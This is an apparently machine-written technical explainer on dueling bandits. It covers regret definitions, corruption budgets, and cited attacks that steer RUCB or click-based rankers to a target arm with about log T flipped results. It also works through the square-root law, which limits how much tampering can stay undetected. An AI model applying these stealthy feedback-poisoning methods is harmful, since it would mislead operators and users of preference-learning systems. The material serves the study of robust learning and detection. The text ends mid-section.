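# Undetected manipulation of pairwise preference feedback in online learning: how much regret it can cause

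## Learning from pairwise comparisons and measuring regret

A dueling bandit is a learning problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options and learns only by comparing them two at a time. The name extends the "multi-armed bandit", a standard model of repeated choice in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, and sees a numerical payout after each pull. The dueling learner instead compares two arms and sees only which one won. Because it relies entirely on these results, anyone who can alter them or the preferences behind them can steer it toward bad arms. Single results are noisy, so small alterations are hard to tell from chance. How much damage they can do before anyone notices depends on how one measures damage and how large the chance variation is.

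The learner has K arms and plays T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round it picks a pair of arms based on all earlier results and observes which one wins. It may pair an arm with itself. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) notes that such a round is a fair coin flip and yields no information. A learner that has found the best arm should still play it against itself, because every other pair includes a worse arm.

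Engineers use comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to rate either on a scale, and their answers are more consistent. A search company can mix the results of two ranking methods and see which method's results users click. A recommender system can offer two items to choose between. For language models, the arms are responses, and the user picks one of two answers to a prompt. The training method in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) draws a prompt each round, obtains one preference label for a pair of responses, and updates the model immediately. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a growing body of work that treats alignment as this kind of sequential process, with human feedback that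 may drift over time.

### The preference matrix and its winners

Each entry P(i,j) of the preference matrix P is the probability that arm i beats arm j, so P(i,j) and P(j,i) add up to 1 and every diagonal entry is one half. The learner observes only wins and losses drawn from these probabilities.

Which arm is best is less obvious than it would be with numerical rewards. A Condorcet winner is an arm that beats every other arm with probability of at least one half (some authors require strictly more). The alternative is to rank arms by Borda score, the probability that an arm beats an opponent drawn uniformly at random from the others. The arm with the highest score is the Borda winner. The two can differ with as few as three arms, as in this matrix from Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*:

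| | against arm 1 | against arm 2 | against arm 3 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arm 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.675 |
| arm 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.700 |
| arm 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

Arm 1 is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the other two arms more often than not. Arm 2 narrowly loses to arm 1 but almost always beats arm 3, so its average score (0.70, from 0.45 and 0.95) is higher than arm 1's (0.675, from 0.55 and 0.80). An algorithm that discards arms with low average scores could therefore discard the Condorcet winner even if every score were exact.

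Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) give an extreme example of this contrast in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*. Arm c beats every other arm with probability 0.51. Arm b beats c with probability 0.49 and every other arm with certainty. With ten arms, c has a Borda score of 0.51 and b has a score of about 0.94, and they think b should clearly win. Arm c is the Condorcet winner, but lowering P(c,b) from 0.51 to 0.49 makes b the Condorcet winner instead, while changing their Borda scores by only about 0.002 each. This fragility matters when an adversary has limited ability to alter preferences.

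A Condorcet winner may not exist. If arm 1 usually beats arm 2, arm 2 usually beats arm 3 and arm 3 usually beats arm 1, each arm usually loses to one of the others. Jamieson and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in a matrix they built from MSLR-WEB10k, a Microsoft web search dataset. A Borda winner always exists because at least one arm must have the highest average chance of winning, though several may tie.

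*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) proves that a Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score under strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if i tends to beat j and j tends to beat k, then i beats k with a probability at least as high as either of those. The three-arm matrix violates it because arm 1 beats arm 3 with probability 0.80, and the condition requires at least 0.95. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a common choice in work on language models, always satisfies this condition because it computes each win probability from the difference between two arms' hidden utilities.

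### Regret

Regret is the total shortfall of the arms the learner played against the best single arm. Each definition of "best" has its own version. Suppose first that P stays the same throughout and has a Condorcet winner a*. The gap of arm i is P(a*,i) − 1/2, the margin by which a* beats it. A round in which the learner plays arms x and y costs the average of their gaps:

Condorcet regret of one round = ½ [P(a*,x) − ½] + ½ [P(a*,y) − ½]

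For the Borda version, write b(i) for the Borda score of arm i and i* for the Borda winner:

Borda regret of one round = b(i*) − ½ [b(x) + b(y)]

The regret of a run is the sum of the regret in each of its T rounds. In the three-arm example, each round of playing arm 1 against arm 3 adds 0.15 to the Condorcet regret and 0.30 to the Borda regret. A learner that plays arm 1 against itself for 10,000 rounds has a Condorcet regret of zero and a Borda regret of 250. If it plays arm 2 against itself instead, its Borda regret is zero and its Condorcet regret is 500. Regret can therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds without any tampering, because the learner pursued one winner and the analyst measured its regret against the other.

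Averaging the two gaps is a conventional way to define regret, and a fairly strict one. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of the field, also covers "weak" regret, which is zero whenever either of the two arms is the Condorcet winner. Weak regret suits a setting where the user takes the better of two offers. The averaged form also counts the worse arm's gap, so it adds regret for every comparison the learner makes merely to gather information.

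### When preferences change

Preferences are stationary, or stochastic, when the same matrix P applies in every round. They are adversarial when each round t has its own matrix P_t and the sequence of matrices can be arbitrary. Adversarial preferences can come from seasonal changes in taste as well as from someone deliberately shifting what users prefer. Falsifying reports of unchanged preferences is a different problem, because regret is then measured against the true matrix. Many analyses assume that the adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, so it cannot react to the learner's choices.

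Once preferences change, "the best arm" needs a new definition. The usual choice is the single arm that would have done best over the whole run, judged in hindsight. For the Borda version, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, take the arm with the highest Borda score summed over all rounds. For direct comparisons, Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, measure regret against a fixed arm k by adding up

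½ [P_t(k,x_t) + P_t(k,y_t) − 1]

over all rounds, where x_t and y_t are the arms played in round t. Regret is the value for whichever k makes the sum largest. With a fixed matrix and a Condorcet winner in the role of k, this is the Condorcet regret defined above.

A more demanding benchmark is the best arm in each round, but no learner can match it in general. Take two arms, A and B, and let a coin toss before each round decide whether A beats B with probability 0.9 or 0.1. Whatever pair the learner picks, its regret against that round's better arm averages 0.2, or 0.2T over T rounds. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, note that regret against a moving benchmark can be of order T unless there is a limit on how often or how far the preferences move. For bandits with numerical rewards, Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal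 Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, gives the regret against a benchmark that may switch arms S times as √((S+1)KT), up to logarithmic factors, so allowing 99 switches multiplies the regret by about ten.

Regret can be negative because the benchmark is a single arm held fixed throughout. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9 for 50 rounds, and then B beats A with probability 0.7 for another 50. A learner that plays A against itself in the first half and B against itself in the second does better than it would by playing either arm throughout. Its regret against A is zero for the first 50 rounds and −0.2 per round after that, for a total of −10. Its regret against B is −20. The regret of the run is the larger of these two values, −10.

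This cannot happen when the matrix is fixed. The learner's overall mix of arms wins exactly half the time against itself, so at least one arm in the mix must win at least half the time against it. It also cannot happen when one arm remains a Condorcet winner in every round, since each term of the sum is then zero or more. Akash and colleagues make that assumption in their Condorcet results and let only the size of the gaps vary. Saha, Koren and Mansour object that it forces the adversary to favor the same arm forever, which defeats much of the purpose of studying changing preferences. The objection is fair for a model of drifting taste, but it has less force when a tamperer wants to hide which arm is best without making another arm best.

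Low regret against a fixed arm also does not guarantee that a learner usually picks the better arm. In the coin-toss example, neither arm performs well over the whole run, so a learner that chooses at random has almost no regret even though half of the arms it shows are losing ones.

### How far a win count strays by chance

Suppose a learner compares the same two arms n times and each arm wins with probability ½. The expected number of wins for the first arm is n/2, but the actual count will rarely equal that. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, each result is exactly ½ away from its average, so its variance, the average squared distance, is ¼. The variances of independent results add, so the variance of the whole count is n/4. Its standard deviation, or typical distance from the expected count, is the square root of that, √n/2.

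For 100 comparisons, this means 50 wins, give or take 5, and the count will lie between 40 and 60 about 95 percent of the time. For 10,000 comparisons, it means 5,000 wins, give or take 50, and for a million, 500,000, give or take 500. The typical deviation grows with n but shrinks as a share of n, from 5 percent to 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent.

The number of wins fluctuates less when a pair is unevenly matched. If one arm wins each of n comparisons with probability p, the standard deviation of its win count is √(n·p(1−p)), which is 0.3√n for p = 0.9. Even matches matter most, though. Deb, Saha and colleagues observe for the Bradley–Terry–Luce model that a learner with low regret has to spend most of its rounds on arms nearly as good as the best, and comparisons between such arms are close to coin flips.

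If one arm beats the other with probability ½ + Δ instead of ½, its expected number of wins in n comparisons rises by Δn. This increase grows faster than the typical random fluctuation of √n/2 and exceeds it after about 1/(4Δ²) comparisons. That takes 25 comparisons for a gap of 0.1 and 2,500 for a gap of 0.01.

### How fast regret has to grow

The same arithmetic largely explains the best regret rates for stationary preferences with a Condorcet winner. A learner that wrongly discards the best arm incurs regret in every remaining round, so one standard deviation is too little evidence for discarding an arm. To keep the risk of this error near 1/T, the learner needs on the order of log T/Δ² comparisons for an arm with gap Δ. Each comparison adds about Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes about log T/Δ, and the total is the sum of these terms over the inferior arms. Saha and Gaillard give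 an algorithm that achieves this rate, and lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

Against adversarial preferences with a Condorcet winner, the best possible regret rate is √(KT). Spreading T rounds over K arms gives each arm about T/K comparisons, which is too few to detect gaps smaller than about √(K/T). Missing a gap of that size for all T rounds adds up to a regret of about √(KT). Akash and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a sequence of preferences, chosen for that learner, that causes this much regret, up to a constant. Saha and Gaillard prove an upper bound of 4√(KT) + 1 on expected regret against any fixed arm. Their bound holds for every sequence of preference matrices, whether or not a Condorcet winner exists. The same algorithm also achieves the logarithmic rate, and it does not need to know in advance which kind of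 preferences it faces.

Saha, Koren and Mansour show that adversarial Borda regret is higher, growing as K^(1/3) T^(2/3), with upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. It grows this fast because finding the Borda winner can require comparisons against arms already known to be poor. Borda regret is also higher when preferences are stationary. Akash and colleagues give a lower bound in which each inferior arm contributes log T divided by the square of its Borda gap.

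The table gives values of these rates for ten arms, ignoring constant factors. In the logarithmic row, all nine inferior arms have a gap of 0.1. The last row is the regret of a learner stuck on one of those arms for the entire run.

| Situation | Growth | T = 1 million | T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, Condorcet winner | sum of log T/Δ | 1,240 | 1,660 |
| Adversarial, Condorcet winner | √(KT) | 3,160 | 31,600 |
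| Adversarial, Borda regret | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 21,500 | 464,000 |
| Stuck on an inferior arm | ΔT | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

In the first three rows, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, which is what people usually mean when they say an algorithm learns. In the last row, it stays at 0.1 however long the run lasts.

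## Who can tamper with comparisons, and how cheaply

Bad luck rarely leaves a good learner stuck on an inferior arm, because the learner requires strong evidence before it rules an arm out. An adversary can fake that evidence by falsifying comparison results. The number it must falsify depends on when it acts and which learner it faces.

### Changed preferences and false reports

Suppose the users of a film service choose film A over film B 60 percent of the time. In a preference shift, an advertising campaign changes users' tastes before the first round, so that they now choose B 60 percent of the time. In feedback corruption, tastes don't change, but an intruder reverses one in three of A's recorded wins, so B appears to win 60 percent of the time. The learner receives the same data in both cases and soon settles on playing B against itself. This is the right choice after the campaign and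 adds no regret, but after the intrusion it adds 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

The appropriate measure of regret depends on what the operator cares about. *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) gives the example of a platform that wants to recommend the ads its users like best. False clicks have no value to such a platform, so its regret should depend on what users actually prefer.

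What a learner can achieve also depends on whether regret is measured in the true rewards or the corrupted ones. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, show this for numerical rewards with two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, an adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it comes up heads. This takes about C swaps and makes the arms look identical during those rounds. A learner with no prior reason to favor either arm must then lose an average of half a point per round in true rewards, or about C in total. If the swapped rewards count as real, however, a learner built for adversarial rewards keeps its regret near √T over T rounds, however many swaps there are. This is possible because its losses on the unswapped rounds cancel against its gains on the swapped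 ones.

Saha and Gaillard also treat preference shifts and feedback corruption separately. Their √(KT) bound covers preference shifts. They prove another bound for feedback corruption, which grows with the amount of corruption.

### What the adversary knows and when it acts

An oblivious adversary fixes all its alterations before the run starts. An adaptive adversary chooses each alteration based on what the learner has done so far. Some adaptive adversaries act before the learner chooses its pair for the round, and others act after.

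Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, study an adversary that acts before the learner chooses. In each round, nature draws a result for every pair of arms. The adversary sees all these results and reverses any it likes. The learner then chooses a pair and observes its result, which may have been reversed. The adversary knows the learner's earlier choices but not the current one. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, use a similar order of moves for numerical rewards, and their adversary also knows the probability that the learner will pick each arm.

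Requiring the adversary to act before the learner picks a pair protects only a learner that randomizes. If the past fully determines the next pair, an adversary that knows the algorithm can predict the pair and do as well as if it acted afterward. When the learner draws its pair at random, the adversary must either guess the pair or alter many results that the learner will never see.

An adversary that acts after the learner chooses a pair wastes no effort on comparisons the learner won't see. Wang, Liu and colleagues analyze such an adversary for numerical rewards in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, and Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) do so for comparisons in *Dueling Bandit*, where they call it a "post-action" attack. Lyu and colleagues present it as a restriction, since their attacker sees one result per round, while the adversary of Agarwal and colleagues sees all of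 them (45 for ten arms). In practice, knowing which result matters helps an attacker more than knowing the other 44. Lyu and colleagues also describe the earlier adversaries as tampering before the learner has acted at all, which understates their power, because the one in Agarwal and colleagues can react in every round to everything the learner has done.

When the liar is a user, it is also realistic to assume that they act after the system has chosen what to show, since someone picking between two answers has seen both. The same is true of the bots that Lykouris and colleagues describe, which run searches to bring up a certain ad and then do not click it, so that the ad looks unpopular and a competitor's ad takes its place.

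An adversary that sees the pair still has to decide which results to reverse. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, simulate four policies:

- reverse every result until the budget runs out;
- reverse results at random;
- reverse a result only when the arm that users tend to prefer has won;
- pick one inferior arm and make it win all its comparisons.

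The last of these is close to the attack on RUCB described below.

### Counting corruption

The corruption budget C is the total amount of feedback corruption over the run. Lykouris and colleagues introduced it to describe data that are mostly uncorrupted, between the extremes of fixed preferences and fully adversarial ones. They take the largest change the adversary makes to any arm's reward in each round and sum these changes over all rounds. Later papers keep the name but measure corruption differently, and the differences can be large.

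For example, an adversary might act before a learner with ten arms chooses which pair to compare. In one round, the adversary reverses all nine results that involve the Condorcet winner and one result between two other arms. The learner then plays a pair whose result the adversary did not reverse.

| What counts toward C | Used by | This round adds |
|---|---|---|
| The largest single change in the round | Lykouris and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues | 1 |
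| Every reversed pair | Agarwal and colleagues, as the overall total | 10 |
| Every reversed pair that includes the Condorcet winner | Saha and Gaillard; Agarwal and colleagues, in their regret bound | 9 |
| Only a reversed result that the learner receives | Lyu and colleagues; Di and colleagues | 0 |

The first row comes from work on numerical rewards and applies to pairwise comparisons by analogy. Two regret bounds that both contain C may therefore differ greatly, even when everything else in them matches.

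Some papers measure the size of the changes instead of counting reversals. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) adds up the magnitude of the corruption applied to each pair the learner presents and limits how fast that sum may grow with T. For changes in win probability, the two measures agree only if the adversary reverses results in one direction. Lowering an arm's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4 over 1,000 comparisons is a total change of 200, and an adversary can achieve this by turning about 200 of the arm's 600 expected wins into losses. If it also turns some losses into wins, it needs more reversals for the same effect.

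### How RUCB chooses its pairs

Relative Upper Confidence Bound, or RUCB, is a widely used dueling bandit learner that makes no check for tampering. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, designed it for fixed preferences with a Condorcet winner. It gives each arm the benefit of the doubt. If arm i has won w of its n comparisons with arm j by round t, its optimistic win rate is

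w/n + √(α ln t / n)

where α is a setting above ½ that controls how much RUCB explores. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the pair accumulates comparisons and rises slowly with t while the pair does not meet. With α = 0.6, the bonus after 100 comparisons is 0.235 in round 10,000. An arm that has won 30 of the 100 has an optimistic rate of 0.535 and might still be the better of the two. An arm that has won only 20 has a rate of 0.435, and RUCB treats it as the loser.

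In each round, RUCB first draws a champion from a candidate set, which contains the arms whose optimistic win rate is at least ½ against every other arm. If the set is empty, it draws from all the arms. If an arm was once the only candidate and has stayed in the set since, it gets half of the probability. RUCB then picks as opponent the arm with the highest optimistic win rate against the champion, counting the champion's rate against itself as ½. Exploration winds down as RUCB pairs the champion with itself, which happens only when every other arm's optimistic win rate against the champion has fallen below ½.

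With honest data, the arm left in RUCB's candidate set is eventually the Condorcet winner, and Zoghi and colleagues prove that regret grows only as K log T. RUCB achieves this by making very few comparisons that involve inferior arms. It therefore rules out an inferior arm, or the best one if something has gone wrong, based on a number of results that grows with log T.

### An attack that needs about K log T flips

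*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that a little tampering is enough in bandits with numerical rewards. The attacker lowers the reward whenever the learner pulls an arm other than a chosen target, and leaves the target's rewards unchanged. Over T rounds, the learner pulls the target nearly every time, while the attacker's total change to the rewards is of order log T.

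Lyu and colleagues extend the idea to comparisons. Their attacker picks a target arm, which may be the worst one, and watches which pair RUCB chooses. If RUCB compares the target with a different arm, the attacker makes the target win the reported comparison with some probability p̃ above ½. Otherwise, including when RUCB compares the target with itself, the attacker does nothing.

From then on, RUCB receives exactly the data it would receive if the preferences were a different fixed matrix, in which the target is the Condorcet winner. All its guarantees still hold, but they apply to that matrix instead of the users' true preferences. If users had held the preferences in that matrix from the first round, the target would have been the right choice, so the attack causes harm only because the reports are false.

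Rivals leave the candidate set in the ordinary way. A rival's reported win rate against the target settles near 1 − p̃, which is below ½. At first the uncertainty bonus makes up the difference. As the two arms keep meeting the bonus shrinks, and once it is smaller than p̃ − ½ the rival's optimistic rate drops below ½. The rival can then no longer be champion. It cannot be the target's opponent either, because the target's rate of ½ against itself is now higher. This exclusion may be temporary at first, because the bonus rises slowly while the two arms do not meet and can lift the rival back to ½. Once the pair has met so often that even the bonus in round T would be too small, the rival is out for the rest of the run. Lyu and colleagues show that this point comes, except with probability δ, by the time the pair has met

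(√(α ln T) + √(½ ln(1/δ)))² / (p̃ − ½)²

times. Take ten arms, 500,000 rounds, α = 0.6, a target that wins 95 percent of its reported comparisons, and a failure probability of 0.001 for each rival. The formula gives 108 comparisons per rival, or 972 for all nine. The attacker reverses at most one result per comparison, so it needs at most 972 flips, fewer than one round in 500. In a run a hundred times longer the figure rises only to 1,170. This is the K log T in the result: K − 1 rivals, each gone after a number of comparisons proportional to log T.

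An attacker who wants to be subtle has to reverse more results in total. Suppose the target truly beats a certain rival 45 percent of the time. To raise its reported rate to 95 percent, the attacker must reverse about half of the results, but the rival drops out after only 108 comparisons, so about 54 reversals are enough. Raising the rate to 55 percent means reversing only a tenth of the results, but the rival then takes about 8,700 comparisons to drop out, and the attacker needs about 870 reversals.

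RUCB also compares rivals with one another, and the attacker leaves those results alone. There are (K−1)(K−2)/2 such pairs, and Zoghi and colleagues proved that RUCB compares each pair, except the winner with itself, on the order of log T times. RUCB therefore compares the target with itself in all but about K² log T rounds. Their sharper analysis reduces this total to K log T plus a term that does not grow with T. This analysis should apply here too, because the attacked learner's data also come from a fixed matrix.

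The bound on comparisons between rivals takes effect only after an initial stage. For ten arms and α = 0.6, the formula for the length of that stage gives more than 10¹⁴ rounds, far beyond a realistic horizon. The evidence that the target takes over in a run of 500,000 rounds comes from simulation.

Lyu and colleagues ran such simulations with ten arms, 500,000 rounds and α = 0.6. The win probability depended on the distance in rank, so neighbors were nearly even and the best arm beat the worst 95 percent of the time. The attacker's target was the worst arm, which it moved to the top of the ranking. This raised the target's win rate against the true best arm from 5 to 95 percent, but its win rate against its closest rival in the false ranking was only 55 percent.

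The learner is scored by counting the arms it plays other than the true winner, up to two per round. Without the attack, this count stayed near zero. Under attack, it rose by about two per round, so almost every comparison involved two wrong arms. Each round that compares the target with itself adds 0.45 to the Condorcet regret, so 500,000 such rounds would add 225,000. The number of flips grew in line with K log T.

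Further tests varied one setting at a time and averaged three runs. The attack needed less tampering when the forced win rate was higher, with the amount roughly inversely proportional to the square of the margin above ½. It needed more when there were more arms or more exploration. All the tests used one family of artificial matrices, so they support the theory but don't show how well the attack would work on real preferences.

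The attacker in this model has access to every comparison that includes the target, which few real attackers have. If an attacker instead controls a random share of those comparisons, and the target truly wins with probability p, that share must exceed (½ − p)/(1 − p) for reversing the target's losses to raise its win rate above ½. The threshold is about 9 percent for a target that wins 45 percent of the time and about 47 percent for one that wins 5 percent. A small group of dishonest users could therefore promote a close runner-up against an unprotected learner, but would struggle to promote the worst arm.

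### Attacks on rankings learned from clicks

An attacker may not need to see other users' feedback. *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) studies systems that show a short ranked list in each round and learn from clicks rather than comparisons. The targeted learners still use the same kind of optimistic estimate as RUCB. In one of the two settings, the user reads the list from the top and clicks the first attractive item. The attackers are a group of users who want certain items on the list. They see the list they are shown and follow a plan fixed in advance.

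The plan has three phases. In the first phase, starting in round one, the attackers click nothing until the learner's optimistic estimate for every item has fallen below a low threshold. In the second, they click only the items they want to promote, which lifts the estimates for those items back above the threshold. In the third, they leave. Each promoted item's true click rate is above the threshold, so honest users click these items often enough to keep their estimates above it after the attackers leave. The learner no longer shows the other items and so collects no new data on them. The uncertainty bonus for these other items rises slowly with time, but the first phase is long enough to keep their estimates below the threshold until round T.

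Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that O(log T) manipulations are enough to make the promoted items appear in all but O(log T) of the T rounds, with probability approaching 1 as T grows. Regret is then linear in T if at least one promoted item does not belong on the list.

The attack was tested on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, with a rating above three stars treated as a click. The learner chose three of ten films in each of 500,000 rounds, and results were averaged over 50 runs. The attack took 11,265 rounds (2.3 percent of the total) when users read from the top, and 12,811 (2.6 percent) when the chance of looking at an item depended on its position. These rounds are consecutive and come at the start, so the attackers have to be the system's only users for more than 11,000 rounds. That is plausible for a new service with few visitors but much less so for an established one.

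The experiments also included a simpler plan with the same number of manipulations. Starting in the first round, the attackers click the highest-ranked promoted item on the list, then stop when they have used up their manipulations. This plan did not produce linear regret because the learner still showed the other films, and honest clicks corrected its estimates after the attackers stopped.

### The same budget against different learners

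A small amount of corruption can cause far more regret in some learners than in others. Agarwal and colleagues report that earlier dueling bandit learners, including RUCB, can have regret linear in the number of rounds T from corruption of order (log T)/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. With gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, (log T)/Δ is about 138. Ignoring constant factors, about 138 reversed results could keep such a learner on an inferior arm for most of the run, with regret near 100,000. Saha and Gaillard prove that an amount C of corruption adds at most 2C to their learner's regret bound, or 276 when C = 138.

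The difference lies in how final a learner's decisions are. Lykouris and colleagues point to learners that permanently remove an arm once the evidence against it looks strong. Corrupting the first few results, again of order log T, can make such a learner remove the best arm. It never plays that arm again, so it gets no new results that could correct the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues' learner avoids this by never dropping an arm completely and by choosing partly at random, so that uncorrupted results keep arriving and the adversary cannot be sure which ones to reverse.

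The bound of 2C does not directly apply to the attack on RUCB. Saha and Gaillard count every altered result that involves the Condorcet winner, whether or not the learner plays that pair, while an attacker who waits to see the pair alters only the results it needs to. Lyu and colleagues propose AA-RUCB, a variant of RUCB for that kind of attacker, with wider confidence bounds that allow for a known number of flips.

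## What it means for tampering to go undetected

A learner that does not know how many false results to allow for can instead test its data for signs of tampering. Any such test will sometimes flag honest results or miss altered ones, so whether an adversary goes undetected depends on the test and on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

### False alarms and misses

Statisticians treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the results come from the honest win probabilities or that someone has altered the results. A test is a rule that determines, for every possible sequence of results, whether to raise an alarm. Its false-alarm rate α is the probability of an alarm when nobody has tampered with the results, and its miss rate β is the probability of no alarm when somebody has.

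Making one of the two rates zero is easy. A rule that never raises an alarm has α = 0 and β = 1, and a rule that always raises one has α = 1 and β = 0. A rule that raises an alarm at random 5 percent of the time has α = 0.05 and β = 0.95. None of these rules uses the data, and each has α + β = 1, so a test with that sum is worthless. A perfect test has a sum of 0. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses this sum to define a hidden radio transmission. The sender stays hidden if even the best test has α + β of at least 1 − ε, for some small ε chosen in advance.

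Whether tampering goes undetected always depends on the particular test and its false-alarm rate. Suppose an operator compares two evenly matched arms 10,000 times and raises an alarm if the first arm wins more than 5,082 times. Without tampering, the count has a standard deviation of 50, so the false-alarm rate is about 5 percent. An adversary who adds 50 wins to the expected count escapes this test about three times in four. Lowering the threshold to 5,050 cuts the adversary's chance of escaping to about one half but raises the false-alarm rate to 16 percent.

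One test may easily detect tampering that another misses. If the adversary raises the arm's win probability by 0.05 for 5,000 comparisons and lowers it by 0.05 for the next 5,000, the expected final number of wins is still 5,000, so a test of the final count has no power to detect the tampering. A test at the halfway point would find about 250 extra wins, or seven standard deviations.

The same detection limits apply to preference shifts and feedback corruption, since both can produce identical data.

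### Single deviations and accumulated ones

Suppose an adversary raises an arm's win probability from 0.50 to 0.51 in every comparison. No single result can reveal this, since wins and losses are both common in an even match. Over a million comparisons, however, the shift adds 10,000 wins on average, which is 20 times the standard deviation of 500 that the count would have without tampering.

A limit on each deviation therefore lets the total grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Limiting the accumulated deviation instead can hold the total to a few standard deviations, which grow only with the square root of that number. The table compares a limit of 0.01 per comparison with a limit of four standard deviations on the sum.

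| Comparisons | Extra wins allowed at 0.01 each | Extra wins allowed by four standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

The limit on single deviations is the stricter of the two up to 40,000 comparisons. After that it becomes steadily more permissive by comparison.

Quality control in factories has long used both approaches. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes the Shewhart chart, which checks each new observation or batch against a threshold and ignores everything earlier. The chart has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, which suits large, sudden faults, but it is slow to catch small, lasting ones. It is useless when each observation is a single win or loss, because a chart that reacts to an excess of wins must then raise an alarm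 at every win or at none.

### The square-root law

How small must a shift be to escape every possible test? The answer requires a measure of how much evidence each result provides. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm of how much more probable the data are under their true source than under the alternative. If a shift of e raises the win probability of an even match to ½ + e, the divergence per result is

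D = (½ + e) ln(1 + 2e) + (½ − e) ln(1 − 2e) ≈ 2e²

For a small shift, the evidence per result is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, because wins count as evidence for tampering, losses count against it, and the two nearly cancel. Halving the shift cuts the evidence per result to about a quarter. For a shift of e = 0.01, the evidence per result, D, is about 0.0002.

Divergences of independent results add up, so n results have a total divergence of about 2ne². The next step uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to any one event. An alarm is such an event. Its probability is 1 − β with tampering and α without, so the best test has α + β equal to 1 minus the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality states that this distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. Half of 2ne² is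 ne², and therefore

α + β ≥ 1 − e√n

When e√n is small, no test does much better than guessing. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses the same argument for a biased coin and notes that the proof applies to every possible decision rule.

For n = 10,000, √n is 100. The table compares the Pinsker bound with the best test's error rates, calculated using the normal approximation. For a steady shift, the best test is a threshold on the win count, because the probability of a sequence under each hypothesis depends only on its number of wins.

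| Shift e | Extra wins | Lower bound on α + β | α + β of the best test | Miss rate when α is 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 93% |
| 0.0025 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 87% |
| 0.005 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 74% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0.32 | 36% |
| 0.02 | 200 | none | 0.05 | 1% |

An adversary who wants to keep α + β at ½ or more can safely use e = 0.5/√n. Over n comparisons, this shifts the total by 0.5√n wins, which is 50 wins in 10,000 comparisons and 500 in a million. The shift per comparison has to shrink as the run gets longer, but the undetected total still grows. It cannot grow much faster than √n, because a total shift of four standard deviations, or 2√n, is already easy to detect.

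The law gives the right order of growth, but its constants can be far off. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* concludes that a rule needs more than 1/(16e²) results to be right 99 percent of the time under both hypotheses. For a shift of e = 0.01, that bound is 625, while the normal approximation gives a requirement of about 54,000.

An adversary can cause the largest total shift within this allowance by spreading the tampering evenly. The total divergence is about twice the sum of the squared shifts, and for a given total shift, this sum is smallest when all the shifts are equal. Fifty extra wins have a divergence of 0.5 when spread evenly over 10,000 comparisons, but 5 when spread evenly over only 1,000 of them.

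Tampering is harder to hide in an uneven match. If the honest win probability is p, the divergence per result is about e²/(2p(1−p)), which is 5.6e² for p = 0.9. If an arm always wins, a single reported loss proves that something has changed. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (Lo and Bloch, 2026) studies secret probing of a communication channel and rules out such cases by assumption, since an eavesdropper could otherwise detect the probes with certainty.

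The same law appears in other problems where someone hides a signal in noise. Bash and colleagues prove that a radio sender can hide on the order of √n bits in n uses of a noisy channel. A sender who tries to hide more either gets caught or sends a message that the receiver cannot reliably decode. They also cite an earlier result for messages hidden in files, where the sender can alter about √n of n symbols without being detected. This is the closer parallel to feedback corruption, which also works by altering individual entries, so adding 50 wins takes 50 false results.

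The calculation favors detection because it assumes the operator knows both the honest win probability and the size of the shift. With less information, a test does worse, and the adversary can tamper more without being detected. If the operator has to estimate the honest probability from early results and the tampering began with the first comparison, the estimate may reflect the tampering.

### Testing after every comparison

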